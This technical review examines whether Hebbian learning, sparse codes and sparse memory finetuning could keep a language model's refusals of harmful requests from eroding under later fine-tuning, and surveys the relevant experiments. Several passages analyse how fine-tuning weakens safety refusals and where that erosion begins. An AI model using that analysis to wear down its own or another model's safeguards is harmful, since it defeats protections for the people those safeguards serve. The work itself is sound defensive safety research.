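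In one simulation, a synapse was strengthened either five or fifty times and then weakened. The weakening lasted after five strengthening events but was only temporary after fifty. If a language model had weights of this kind, refusals learned from many examples might partly recover by themselves after a short fine-tune. The timing of safety training would matter too. Three strengthening events had the largest lasting effect when they were about 40 time steps apart, which suggests spreading safety examples out instead of training on them in one block.

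All these lifetimes assume memories are random and unrelated. Benna and Fusi also found that performance falls drastically when strengthening and weakening events are out of balance. The cascade model is less sensitive to imbalance, particularly if the probabilities of moving between hidden levels adjust to it. A series of fine-tunes that all teach a model to answer directly could produce such an imbalance in the connections behind refusal.

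Deistler and colleagues propose a simpler protection, which slows changes to large weights. They show that in a sparse associative network the size of a weight is a rough guide to its importance, which EWC estimates from stored examples. The rule could therefore protect a synapse without any record of earlier training. In a simulation with 100 units, one version of the rule froze large weights completely. The network held about 60 patterns, close to the theoretical maximum, then lost all of them at once when more arrived. With another version, which slowed the changes smoothly, the network forgot gradually. Deistler and colleagues expect new patterns to eventually overwrite old ones under rules of this kind.

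### A gradient step has the same form

For a single layer with input x, output y and target t, a gradient step on the squared error is ΔW = η (t − y) xᵀ, and a Hebbian step is ΔW = η y xᵀ. Both contain the factor xᵀ, so with either rule the change in the response to an old input is proportional to x_new·x_old. If the two inputs don't overlap, neither rule changes the old response. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore still have the main protection of a sparse code.

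In the sparse coding networks that Safa surveys, the Hebbian update is a gradient step on the error in reconstructing the input.

Where the rules differ, the error usually limits the damage. In the earlier example, the memory has 100 active units out of 2,000. With η set to 0.01, storing a pair once produces an output of exactly 1. The network has learned to output +1, for refusal, in response to a harmful request. A harmless request overlaps with the harmful one by 5 per cent and should produce −1. Training then repeats the harmless request twenty times.

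With the output held at −1, each Hebbian update subtracts 0.05 from the response to the harmful request. After 20 updates, that response has fallen from 1 to 0, while the response to the harmless request has overshot its target of −1 and reached −19.95. Gradient descent reaches the target in one step and then stops because the error is zero, which leaves the response to the harmful request at 0.95.

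The advantage is smaller if the training uses twenty different harmless requests that overlap by 5 per cent with the harmful request and with each other. The Hebbian rule again reduces the old response to 0. Gradient descent leaves it at 0.33, because training on each request also reduces the error on the next.

So at the same overlap, the plain Hebbian rule does more harm here than the gradient descent it would replace. Oja's rule or a limit on the weights would stop the overshoot, but each causes forgetting in its own way. In a deep network, gradient descent still multiplies input activity by an error signal at every weight matrix, so low overlap should help there too. A purely local rule has no access to those error signals.

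The Hebbian rule has one advantage over gradient descent. Suppose refusing and answering have separate output units, and training holds the "refuse" unit at zero during a harmless task. The Hebbian rule then leaves all of that unit's connections unchanged. Gradient descent would correct any faint activity in the unit, which would slightly weaken its response to harmful requests that overlap with the task.

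### Refusals that later training never uses

Suppose a developer stores refusals in a Hebbian memory once and then trains the model on medicine, law and programming, with no further harmful requests. If the memory has no limits or decay, disuse alone does not weaken the refusals, because the connections to the "refuse" unit change only when that unit is active. They could last through any number of updates.

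The model could still stop refusing, because later training strengthens connections from many of the same inputs to the "answer" unit. If two stored dosage questions each share 60 active units with the request for a poison, that request gives the "answer" unit an input of 120 and the "refuse" unit 100. The model then answers, even though the refusal is still in the weights. This would resemble the damaged chat models that began to refuse again after retraining on only ten examples.

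When weights have limits or decay, later memories gradually erase the refusal if disuse leaves it unrenewed. In the table above, a code with 5 per cent of units active loses its first memory after about 640 others, whereas a single fine-tune in the sequential studies used 5,000 examples. The comparison is rough, because many of those examples teach nearly the same thing and the figure of 640 is based on the assumption that later memories use the "refuse" unit as often as any other. But a bounded memory would probably need either slower hidden variables or regular replay to keep refusals through a long series of updates.

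Erosion should also be uneven. The model should first stop refusing the harmful requests closest to the questions it has newly learned to answer, and should keep refusing those that have little in common with the new data for a long time. After medical training, for example, a model might answer requests about poisons while still refusing to help with fraud. The average attack success rate would hide this pattern, but a developer could check for it by measuring how much the model's internal representation of each harmful test request overlaps with those of the fine-tuning data, and whether refusals fail first where the overlap is greatest.

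## What have experiments with sparse and Hebbian networks shown?

Most experiments use the same kind of test. A network learns to recognise two classes of image, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then two more, and so on, without seeing the earlier images again. At the end it must sort test images from all the classes, with no indication of which pair each image came from. A network without protection against forgetting usually classifies only the last pair correctly, so after five pairs it scores about 20 per cent.

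The networks have between ten and 20,000 hidden units, which is tiny compared with a language model. None of the experiments tested a behaviour that, like refusal, must hold across all inputs. To remember the digit 3, a network only has to answer correctly when shown a 3, but a model that refuses harmful requests has to recognise them in any subject, including those covered by later training, and still answer harmless requests that resemble them.

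### A memory modelled on the fruit fly

Fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, and later lessons about other smells don't erase the memory. In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021) turned the circuit behind this ability into a learning algorithm.

In the fly, about 50 types of neuron carry information about a smell to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up the signals from roughly six of them. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5 per cent of Kenyon cells. The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that drive behaviours such as approach and avoidance. When a shock accompanies a smell, dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to an output neuron that drives approach, and leaves the other connections unchanged.

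The algorithm has a similar layout. A fixed random layer expands the input about fortyfold, only the most active units stay on, and each class has its own output unit. If φᵢ is the activity of unit i, one training example changes the weights by

Δwᵢⱼ = βφᵢ if j is the correct class, and 0 otherwise

where β is the learning rate. This is the basic Hebbian rule with the correct output held at 1 and the others at 0. A cap keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

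Shen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 classes of digits and clothing, taught in ten lessons of two classes each, and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, taught in 25 lessons of four. The hidden layer had 3,200 units in the first test and 20,000 in the second. A frozen network, already trained by gradient descent on other images, converted each picture into 84 or 512 features, and the algorithm learned from these features rather than from raw pixels.

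After the first ten classes, the fly model scored 86 per cent. A method that replays imitations of old activity scored 77, GEM (the forerunner of A-GEM) 69, EWC 58 and an unprotected network 19. The other four all used backpropagation on the same features. By the end of the ten lessons, the fly model's accuracy on each lesson had fallen by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 42 for the replay method, GEM and EWC.

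The unprotected network had the same frozen features and still forgot almost everything, so the fly model's success can't come from the features alone. Shen and colleagues tested the other ingredients by replacing them one at a time. With sparse activity, final accuracy on digits and clothing was 75 per cent under the Hebbian rule and 54 per cent under gradient descent. Without sparse activity, accuracy averaged 7 per cent across the two rules, barely better than guessing. Most of the retention therefore came from sparse activity, and the Hebbian rule was almost useless without it. In the sparse network, however, the rule roughly doubled accuracy on the photographs, from 21 to 41 per cent.

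### Learning without correcting mistakes

The fly rule resembles the perceptron rule, an early learning rule that changes a network's connections only when its answer is wrong. The perceptron rule then strengthens the connections to the correct output and weakens those to the incorrect output the network gave. The fly rule never weakens the connections to the incorrect output, and it strengthens those to the correct output even when the answer was already right.

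Shen and colleagues tested all four combinations. Learning from every example worked better than learning only from mistakes. Of the two rules that learned from every example, the fly rule, which left the wrong output alone, worked better.

Weakening connections to the wrong output causes forgetting when two classes look alike. Suppose a network already trained on the digit 3 is learning the digit 5 and classifies a 5 as a 3. The perceptron weakens the connections from the active units to "3". Real 3s activate many of the same units, so the network starts to classify them as 5s. In the experiments, this effect was stronger for 3 and 5 than for 3 and 4. With the fly rule, the shared units stay connected to both outputs and roughly cancel out, so the units that differ determine the classification. However, the network also learns to tell similar classes apart more slowly.

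The fly model has a separate output unit for each response, whereas the earlier calculation, in which a Hebbian rule did more damage than gradient descent, used a single unit for both refusing and answering. The two results therefore need not conflict.

An "answer" unit could still grow strong enough to override refusals, as in the earlier example of the dosage questions. These image tests don't show whether that would happen, because their classes are about equal in size, whereas a fine-tuning set might contain thousands of ordinary questions and no harmful requests. The fly algorithm has an optional decay term, which Shen and colleagues set to zero. Decay could limit the growth, but it would also weaken the refusals.

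They also proved a condition under which the rule is certain to separate the classes. Suppose each class contains at most N varieties of input, and the cosine similarity between any two varieties is at most s. The rule succeeds if two varieties with similarity s share less than 1/N of their active units. For one kind of random expansion, the shared fraction is about a^(1−s), where a is the fraction of units that are active. With 5 per cent of units active, inputs with a similarity of 0.5 share about 22 per cent of their active units, so the guarantee covers up to four varieties per class. At a similarity of 0.9, they share about 74 per cent, and the guarantee covers only one. Harmful requests come in many more varieties than that, and some closely resemble harmless questions, so the rule might work for them but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

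### Sparse activity with backpropagation

Sparse Distributed Memory is a model of memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. Each neuron has an address, and the network stores a pattern by adding it to the contents of every neuron whose address is close to the pattern's. To recall the pattern, the network adds up the contents of the neurons whose addresses are closest to a cue. Bricken, Davies and colleagues built a trainable version in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) and pointed out that the fly model is another form of Sparse Distributed Memory.

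Bricken and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer in which only the k most active units stay on. Unlike in the fly model, they train the weights both into and out of that layer, and they use backpropagation. They regard backpropagation as an efficient substitute for Hebbian rules, but using it means their results are evidence about sparse activity rather than local learning.

They also tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, which they split into five lessons. A frozen network again supplied the features. With 10,000 hidden units, ten of them active for each image, the sparse network scored 71 per cent, compared with 65 for EWC and 21 for an ordinary network. The fly model scored 82 per cent, although it trained on each image only once while the other networks made 2,000 passes per lesson. Combining the sparse network with EWC gave 86 per cent, the highest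 score among the networks trained in lessons. A network trained on all ten classes together scored 93.

Limiting the number of active units wasn't enough by itself. A smaller version of the full design, with 1,000 units, scored 63 per cent. Accuracy fell to 20 per cent if the weights of different units could have different lengths, or if the hidden units had adjustable biases (constants added to their input). A few units with large weights or biases were then active for every image, so each lesson overwrote the same units. Adjustable biases on the output units also reduced accuracy to 20 per cent, because the network learned to favour the classes in the current lesson whatever the image.

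The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered almost as much. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam cut accuracy from 63 to 23 per cent. Adam applies a running average of past gradients, so it keeps changing a unit's weights after the unit has fallen silent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, so a sparse code would not keep the weights of silent units still unless the developer also changed the optimiser.

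The sparse network did not need pretrained features, since the methods kept the same ranking when they learned from raw pixels. But it did need each image to produce the same input throughout training. When Bricken and colleagues trained sparse layers together with the rest of an image network, many units stopped responding to any input and the network failed to retain what it had learned. They suspect this was largely because the inputs to the sparse layers kept changing. Fine-tuning a language model would cause the same problem for any sparse layer that receives its input from layers that are still learning.

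### Freezing old units and adding new ones

Morawiecki, Krutsylo and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Continual Representation Learning*, protect old memories more directly. Their method, HebbCL, uses a single layer in which only the unit that responds most strongly to an image learns from it:

w ← w + ε(x − w)

This update moves the unit's weights w towards the image x, so the unit gradually becomes a template for similar images. The algorithm also rescales the weights to keep them bounded. When the data have labels, it freezes all the weights after training on each class and adds new units for the next. To classify an image, it adds up the activity of each class's units and chooses the class with the highest total.

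With 640 units, HebbCL scored 93.3 per cent on the ten digits and EWC scored 18.9. EfficientPackNet, which also reserves part of the network for each task, scored 99.4. On CIFAR-10, using raw pixels and 2,000 units, HebbCL scored 40.9 per cent and the best competing method scored 17.4.

Freezing weights preserves them whatever rule trained them, so HebbCL's retention of old classes is weak evidence that Hebbian learning prevents forgetting. The network can forget an old class only if newer units respond more strongly than the older ones to images of that class.

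Another version, which works without labels, freezes a unit once its weights closely match an image and adds a new unit in its place. Morawiecki and colleagues tested how well the resulting groups of digits matched the true classes. The full method scored 63.1 per cent, compared with 48.6 per cent for neither freezing nor adding units. Freezing without adding units scored 29.0 per cent because the network ran out of units that could still learn. On Omniglot, a harder set of characters from 50 alphabets, the full method scored 14.1 per cent and the version without freezing or added units scored 14.5 per cent.

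A provider could freeze the units that store refusals and add new ones with every update, but the model would keep growing. The frozen units would also need to keep receiving the same patterns as before. HebbCL's units do, because they take the pixels directly as input.

### Controlling when a unit learns

A network can also protect old memories by restricting when its units learn. *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (Aguiar and Hennig, 2024) uses 500 units that inhibit one another and learn to represent small images as combinations of parts, such as bars. In the asynchronous version, a unit changes its incoming weights only when its activity passes a threshold, and must then wait before changing them again.

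Aguiar and Hennig showed the network three sets of images in succession. At the end, it could still reconstruct the first two sets, while a standard Hebbian network had overwritten them. Both networks had similarly sparse activity when they learned the first set, so sparse activity alone can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the threshold, which stops units that respond only weakly to a new image from shifting their weights towards it. The protection lasts only while the network has spare units for new patterns.

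Li and Choa's feedback network shows how training with a local rule can erase something as simple as one pair of patterns. The network has four 10 × 10 weight matrices, two that produce the output and two that feed reconstructions of earlier activity back into the network. When training switched from the first pair of patterns to the second, the connections into the first pair's output units lost more strength than they had gained. A trace of the first pair survived in the feedback connections, but these don't determine the response.

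The two pairs interfere even though they have different input units. One likely reason is that the hidden units are half active even without input, so every pattern activates much of the hidden layer. The rule's error term also pushes down any output that isn't part of the current lesson. When Li and Choa removed this term, training on the second pair no longer clearly suppressed the first, but the network could no longer hold both pairs when training alternated between them. As in the perceptron tests, correcting wrong outputs helped keep lessons separate but also erased older ones.

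### Hebbian repair after ordinary training

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, use a Hebbian rule to repair forgetting after it happens, whereas the methods so far try to prevent it. The network first learns a new task by backpropagation. It then enters a "sleep" phase, in which it receives random noise instead of training images. Pixels that were brighter on average in all the earlier training are switched on more often in the noise. A connection grows stronger when both its units are active, and weaker when the receiving unit is active but the sending unit is silent.

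In networks with two hidden layers, adding sleep after each of five tasks raised final accuracy from 19.5 to 48.5 per cent on digits and from 19.0 to 44.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks received visual features already extracted by frozen layers. When 200 bird species were split into two tasks, sleep raised accuracy on the first task from 5 to 63 per cent but reduced accuracy on the second from 95 to 45 per cent.

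Tadros and colleagues examined the mechanism in a network that learned four small images in two lessons. After the second lesson, the first image still activated its correct output but activated one of the newer outputs more strongly. Sleep weakened the connections from the old images' distinctive pixels to the newer outputs, so the correct output was again the most active. In a larger network, sleep also made activity sparser and nearly eliminated the correlation between the patterns for different digits. Here the Hebbian rule helped create the sparse code, whereas the fly model starts with one. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* reports a similar benefit in a network whose units communicate by brief pulses, as nerve cells do.

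This kind of repair might suit refusal, since damaged chat models often seem to retain the ability to refuse. It would need no stored safety examples. But developers normally have such examples, and sleep helps less when more are available. Tadros and colleagues combined sleep with iCaRL, a method that replays stored images. With 100 stored images, sleep raised accuracy on digits from 65.5 to 78.1 per cent. With 2,000, accuracy was 92.9 per cent without sleep and 92.7 per cent with it.

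### How strong were the rival methods?

Four of these studies compared their own method with EWC on ten digits or on CIFAR-10, and EWC's scores varied widely. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last lesson, except for the figures from Shen and colleagues, which are for the first ten of their 20 classes, halfway through training.

| Study | Images | EWC | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
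| Shen and colleagues | Digits | 58 | 86 |
| Morawiecki and colleagues | Digits | 18.9 | 93.3 |
| Tadros and colleagues | Digits | 20.4 | 48.5 |
| Bricken and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 65 | 71 |
| Morawiecki and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| Tadros and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 44.6 |

Some of the variation comes from the inputs, because pretrained features are much easier to classify than raw pixels. Tuning also affects the results. Bricken and colleagues found that earlier work had underestimated EWC, and they improved it by choosing its settings carefully and rescaling the network's outputs during training. Their sparse network beat this improved version by only six points, so the large margins in some of the other studies may partly reflect poorly tuned baselines.

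EWC is also a weak baseline for protecting refusal, since gradient projection did much better in the Llama-2 experiment. Tadros and colleagues tested one projection method, which scored higher than sleep on digits (77.0 per cent against 48.5 per cent) but lower on CIFAR-10 (34.2 per cent against 44.6 per cent).

### A learned control signal

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, add a signal that tells the whole network when to learn. Their main network has two or three hidden layers, usually of 200 units each. It combines fixed weights with plastic weights P, which start at zero and change after each answer:

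P ← λP + η · m · yxᵀ

The factor λ allows for decay, although most of the experiments used no decay. The product yxᵀ is the usual Hebbian term. The control signal m is a single number that a small second network calculates from the main network's activity and from whether the answer was right. This signal can strengthen, reverse or stop the Hebbian change.

Training runs for as many as 100,000 practice episodes. In each episode, the network learns about a new set of random items by the Hebbian rule alone. Gradient descent then adjusts the fixed weights and the control network, but not the plastic weights, so that Hebbian learning will work better in the next episode. Using one learning process to improve another in this way is called meta-learning.

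Levine and colleagues taught networks two tasks, one after the other. One task is to rank eight items after seeing only neighbouring pairs, for example inferring that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. The other is to work out which items belong to the same group. After teaching both tasks, they tested the networks on each, using pairs the networks had not seen. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

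| Method | Ranking, learned first | Grouping, learned second | Grouping, learned first | Ranking, learned second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two control signals | 87.7 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 88.8 |
| AutoHebb, one control signal | 70.0 | 56.7 | 54.8 | 63.7 |
| Hebbian with meta-learning, no control signal | 71.6 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| Gradient descent with meta-learning and a control signal | 63.0 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 61.7 |
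| A-GEM | 87.4 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| EWC | 50.7 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

Only the version with two control signals did well on both tasks in both orders. A-GEM matched it on the ranking task when that task came first, but scored close to chance on the other three tests. However, the comparison was uneven because the meta-learning methods, unlike A-GEM and EWC, had been trained beforehand on sequences of these two tasks. The results for the version with a single control signal came from only three runs and varied widely.

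AutoHebb doesn't depend on sparse activity. Its items are random patterns of 100 numbers, which typically overlap by only about 10 per cent, so they interfere little even when every unit is active. New learning can still change how the network uses old memories. After learning two separate rankings, a network could join them when it saw how the last item of one compared with the first item of the other, and it then ranked unseen pairs across the two lists with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A few examples therefore changed its answers about many items they didn't include. This is useful for reasoning but could be dangerous if the new examples taught the model to comply with a harmful request.

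The control signal also stops learning when it is no longer needed. When a trained network saw the same pair 100 more times, the signal fell to zero within about 20 repetitions, and accuracy on other pairs barely changed. A plain Hebbian rule would have kept changing the weights. In the simplified networks that Levine and colleagues analysed, the plastic weights changed only after wrong answers. The fly model, however, did better when it learned from every example, perhaps because it has a separate output for each class, whereas AutoHebb uses one output for both answers.

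A developer could try the same approach with refusal, by simulating many fine-tunes and using gradient descent to find fixed weights and control signals that keep refusals intact. The model would then have been trained to keep its refusals, but only through the kinds of update in the simulation. In AutoHebb, training on small problems carried over only partly to larger ones. Networks trained to rank eight items could rank 14, but with 20 items they fell to chance on some pairs. This training also takes a lot of computation, because gradient descent has to work back through every step of each simulated episode. Training a network with two hidden layers on two small tasks took 26 hours on an H100, a processor built for training large AI models.

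## Do sparse updates reduce forgetting in language models?

Most of the evidence from language models concerns sparse updates by gradient descent, without a Hebbian rule. The main experiment uses a memory layer, a part of a transformer that looks up a few entries in a large table of trainable vectors. Each input activates only a small part of this layer, as in the fruit-fly model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts by changing a few hundred table entries at a time. The model forgot much less than models trained in the usual ways.

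### How sparse memory finetuning works

The feedforward network in an ordinary transformer layer applies all its weights to every token. Lin and colleagues built a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced the feedforward network in layer 12 with a table of one million entries. Each entry has a key and a value, both lists of numbers.

For each token, the layer turns the model's internal activity into a query and finds the 32 keys that have the largest inner product with it. It converts these 32 inner products into weights sᵢ that add up to 1. The lookup returns a weighted sum of the matching values:

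y = Σ sᵢvᵢ

Four of these lookups run in parallel, so each token reads at most 128 of the million entries.

A batch of training text still reads thousands of entries, and many of them serve general purposes such as grammar. To find the entries that are specific to the new material, the training software scores each one with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

score of entry i = (its share of the batch's reads) × log((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

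B is the number of background batches, which are 1,000 samples of general pretraining text, and Bᵢ is the number of those batches that read entry i. An entry with 1 per cent of the batch's reads scores 0.069 if no background batch reads it, while an entry with 5 per cent scores zero if every background batch does.

The software then updates the values of the 500 entries with the highest scores. All the keys, the other values and the rest of the model stay frozen. The software ranks the entries again for the next batch.

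### Learning 1,000 facts

Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 trivia questions as statements and trained the model on one fact at a time, in batches of 64 paraphrases. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse updates, although the model learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

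Any method can reduce forgetting by teaching the model less, so they also varied the learning rates, the size of the LoRA matrices and the number of entries trained. Sparse training still gave the best combinations of learning and remembering. The model also forgot less with sparse training when it learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 entries trained at each step.

Each step in the trivia experiment changed 0.05 per cent of the table, but 1,000 steps could change up to half of it, so which entries change may matter as much as how many.

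Further tests support this. When every entry that a batch read was trained, the model learned about as much but forgot more, so reading only a few entries per token was not enough protection. Ranking entries only by their share of reads, without the background text, also caused more forgetting. When only 50 entries were trained, this ranking also made the model worse at learning the new facts.

Forgetting also depended on the background text. Using the trivia questions themselves as the background led to much more forgetting, because the ranking no longer steered updates away from entries used for other subjects. Using NaturalQuestions, the test of old knowledge, worked about as well as general text.

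The choice of optimiser also affected forgetting. Lin and colleagues first trained every method with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and sparse training already caused the least forgetting. Switching sparse training to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further. They point to three features of AdamW that can interact badly with sparse updates. Momentum, the running average of past gradients, also caused forgetting in Bricken and colleagues' sparse network. Weight decay can shrink entries that no batch has selected. AdamW also adapts the step size for each weight, which can give larger steps to entries that rarely receive a gradient.

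Plain gradient descent helped the other methods less. The LoRA run that learned most raised its score on the new facts from about 0.36 to 0.58, while its NaturalQuestions score fell from 0.14 to 0.09. That is less forgetting than with AdamW, but the run also learned less than sparse training, which scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

### Adding a memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues' model had its memory table from the start of pretraining, but providers would have to add one to most existing models. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feedforward networks in the half-billion-parameter chat model Qwen-2.5-0.5B with memory layers. They then trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement. Sparse updates then taught the model new facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning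 made the model worse at school maths.

The same four researchers ran a more detailed comparison on the same model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), training it on 60,000 medical exam questions. Replacing the feedforward networks with the memory did lasting damage, so their better version kept the networks and added the memory's output to the networks' output. They also tried a new rule for ranking memory entries, based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike TF-IDF, which counts only how many background batches read an entry, the new rule counts how often they read it.

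| Training | Medical questions, % correct | Perplexity on general text (lower is better) | Trivia, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Sparse, KL ranking | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Sparse, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The sparse methods hardly harmed the old abilities, but they taught the model less than LoRA did. The gain was 2.5 points with the new rule and 0.2 with the original one, compared with 4.6 for LoRA. The original rule's gain rose to 2.5 points when training could adjust how strongly the memory contributed to each layer's output.

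This comparison is weaker evidence than the trivia experiment because Gupta and colleagues used only one learning rate for each method. A LoRA run with a lower learning rate might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. The sparse models also had extra training on general conversations, which may explain why their perplexity was better than the original model's. The tables were much smaller, with 16,384 entries in each of three layers, so each step changed about 3 per cent of them.

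Sparse updates don't require a memory table. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) describes a method that trains about 10 per cent of the attention heads in an ordinary transformer and freezes the feedforward layers. This caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA.

### Hebbian weights that change during reading

Some transformers use Hebbian updates, but only as a short-term memory. The updates change a set of "fast" weights with every token the model processes, while gradient descent trains the ordinary, "slow" weights beforehand.

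Chaudhary added fast weights w to the feedforward networks of small transformers. They start at zero for each new sequence and change after every token:

w ← (1 − η)w + η · α · (p qᵀ)

Here p is the activity entering the layer and q the activity leaving it, so p qᵀ is the usual Hebbian product. Each connection has its own learning rate α, and the network computes the control signal η, which determines how much it learns from each token. The alternative rule replaces the Hebbian product with the gradient of a loss that the network computes from its own outputs.

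The advantage of the Hebbian rule was modest. In one test, the network saw one labelled image from each of five classes and then had to classify new images, so guessing would score 20 per cent. On everyday photographs, accuracy was 31.9 per cent with the Hebbian rule, 27.4 with the gradient rule and 28.9 without fast weights. In a task that involved copying a short sequence after a delay, recall was 74.5 per cent with the gradient rule and 72.7 with the Hebbian rule. On an easier test of linking cues to rewards, the network without fast weights did best. In networks with eight layers, training was stable with the Hebbian rule but not with the gradient rule, although the extra layers brought little improvement.

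A closely related form of Hebbian learning is already part of some language-model designs. In ordinary attention, each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q. The model compares the current query with all the keys so far, applies the softmax function to turn the results into weights, and uses these to average the values. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show what happens without the softmax. The output becomes

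y = Σ v(k·q) = (Σ v kᵀ)q

The model can therefore store the whole history in one matrix W, which it updates after each token by

W ← W + v kᵀ

This is the Hebbian rule for a linear associative memory, with the key as the input pattern and the value as the stored answer. Overlapping keys interfere in the same way, and the softmax reduces this interference by concentrating the weight on the best matches. Irie and Gershman note that the basic linear version performs much worse than ordinary attention. Later designs improve on it. Mamba2 makes old contents decay, while DeltaNet uses an error-driven rule:

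W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here v − Wk is the error in the value that the memory already returns.

Fast weights don't solve safety erosion. Chaudhary's fast weights reset to zero with each new sequence, so nothing stored in them during one conversation can damage refusals in the next. For the same reason, they can't retain medical knowledge or a new programming skill between conversations. A provider that wants lasting changes still has to train the slow weights, and gradient descent on those can erode refusals as before. If the provider instead kept the fast weights between conversations, they would suffer the same interference and fading as other lasting Hebbian memories.

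### Separate modules for separate inputs

Another way to keep updates apart is to add a new module for each task and activate it only when it is relevant. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Little by Little*, do this with very small modules. LoRA's change to a weight matrix, BA, is a sum of simple associations:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + …

Each aᵢ acts as a key and each bᵢ as a value, so every term has the form of a Hebbian memory, although gradient descent trains it. Ordinary LoRA uses all the terms for every input. Lu and colleagues' method, MoRAM, compares the input with each key and uses only the best-matching terms. After each task it freezes the existing terms and adds new ones.

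They tested it on TRACE, a series of language tasks, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. By the end, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 18.5 for ordinary LoRA, 6.0 for EWC and 3.5 for the best competing method.

Experiments on CLIP, a model that links images and text, show which parts of the method helped. Selecting terms by their own keys worked no better than training a separate router to select them, with final accuracy of 69.9 and 69.8 per cent, respectively. Adding a step that concentrates the weight on the best matches raised accuracy to 79.6 per cent, and the full method reached 80.9 per cent. The same step made no difference when each module was a whole LoRA adapter, so the gain seems to require both small modules and sharp selection.

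Freezing old terms protects what they store, but new terms can still affect old behaviour. During training, the weights of the selected terms add up to 1, so every input activates some of them. At inference, MoRAM drops terms that match the input too weakly, so the model responds to a harmful request as the original model would only if no added term matches the request well.

*CLEAR* (2026) reverses this arrangement by putting the safety behaviour in the added module. It freezes a chat model and adds a LoRA adapter ΔW that has learned safe replies to harmful requests. A small network, the gate, reads the model's internal activity for the prompt and gives it a score g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

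h′ = (W + gΔW)h

A harmless prompt should get a score near 0, which leaves the original model almost unchanged. The training data consisted of about 129,000 harmless and 133,000 harmful prompts.

This table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 |
| Full safety fine-tuning | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 |
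| Safety LoRA, always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 |
| CLEAR | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 |

The original model's scores are so different here partly because the test prompts differ from those in the sequential fine-tuning study of the same model. The gate worked less well with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. CLEAR raised over-refusal from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent, while the always-on LoRA adapter lowered it slightly.

The gate doesn't always separate harmful prompts cleanly from harmless ones. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful prompts scored only 0.09 higher on average, yet the attack success rate fell from 22.5 to 0.25 per cent. The adapter must have been about as active for many harmless prompts as for harmful ones. The gap in average scores grew to 0.24 in a seven-billion-parameter model. If a harmful prompt gets a low score, the adapter does little and the model relies on its original safety training.

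None of these experiments fine-tuned the model on new tasks after adding CLEAR. Doing so would make the gate's input drift, just as it would for a Hebbian module that stores refusals. A provider could avoid this by keeping the original model frozen, putting each new task in its own adapter, and switching all the adapters off while the gate reads the prompt. Each prompt's gate score would then stay the same after any number of updates. But the safety adapter would have to work alongside task adapters that didn't exist when it was trained, and their combined effect might not be a refusal.

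To repair models after harmful fine-tuning, *SLDR* (2026) adds a conditional adapter to a small set of layers that strongly affect refusal.

### Ranking entries against safety prompts

The memory-table experiments measured factual knowledge and general skills such as maths and predicting text, but not refusal. Lin and colleagues used a base model, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to refuse. Retaining facts is also weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, since Guo, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning could destroy refusals while leaving most science knowledge intact.

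The background text could also include safety prompts. The ranking would then steer updates away from entries that the model accesses when it refuses harmful requests. The test with NaturalQuestions as the background suggests that the ranking can protect a chosen ability, although NaturalQuestions worked no better there than general text.

Sparse memory finetuning freezes the keys and the rest of the model, so the memory entries the model reads for a harmful request depend only on the request, unless an update changes one of those entries. If an update avoids all the entries the model reads for the request and its refusal, the response stays exactly the same. A separate Hebbian module has no such guarantee, which gives sparse memory finetuning an important advantage for preserving safety behaviours.

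Avoiding every such entry is probably impractical. A 20-token request can read up to 2,560 entries, so about 400 requests could cover the whole table if they shared none. Real requests share many entries, particularly for common words, but protecting every entry that thousands of requests read might still leave little room for new learning.

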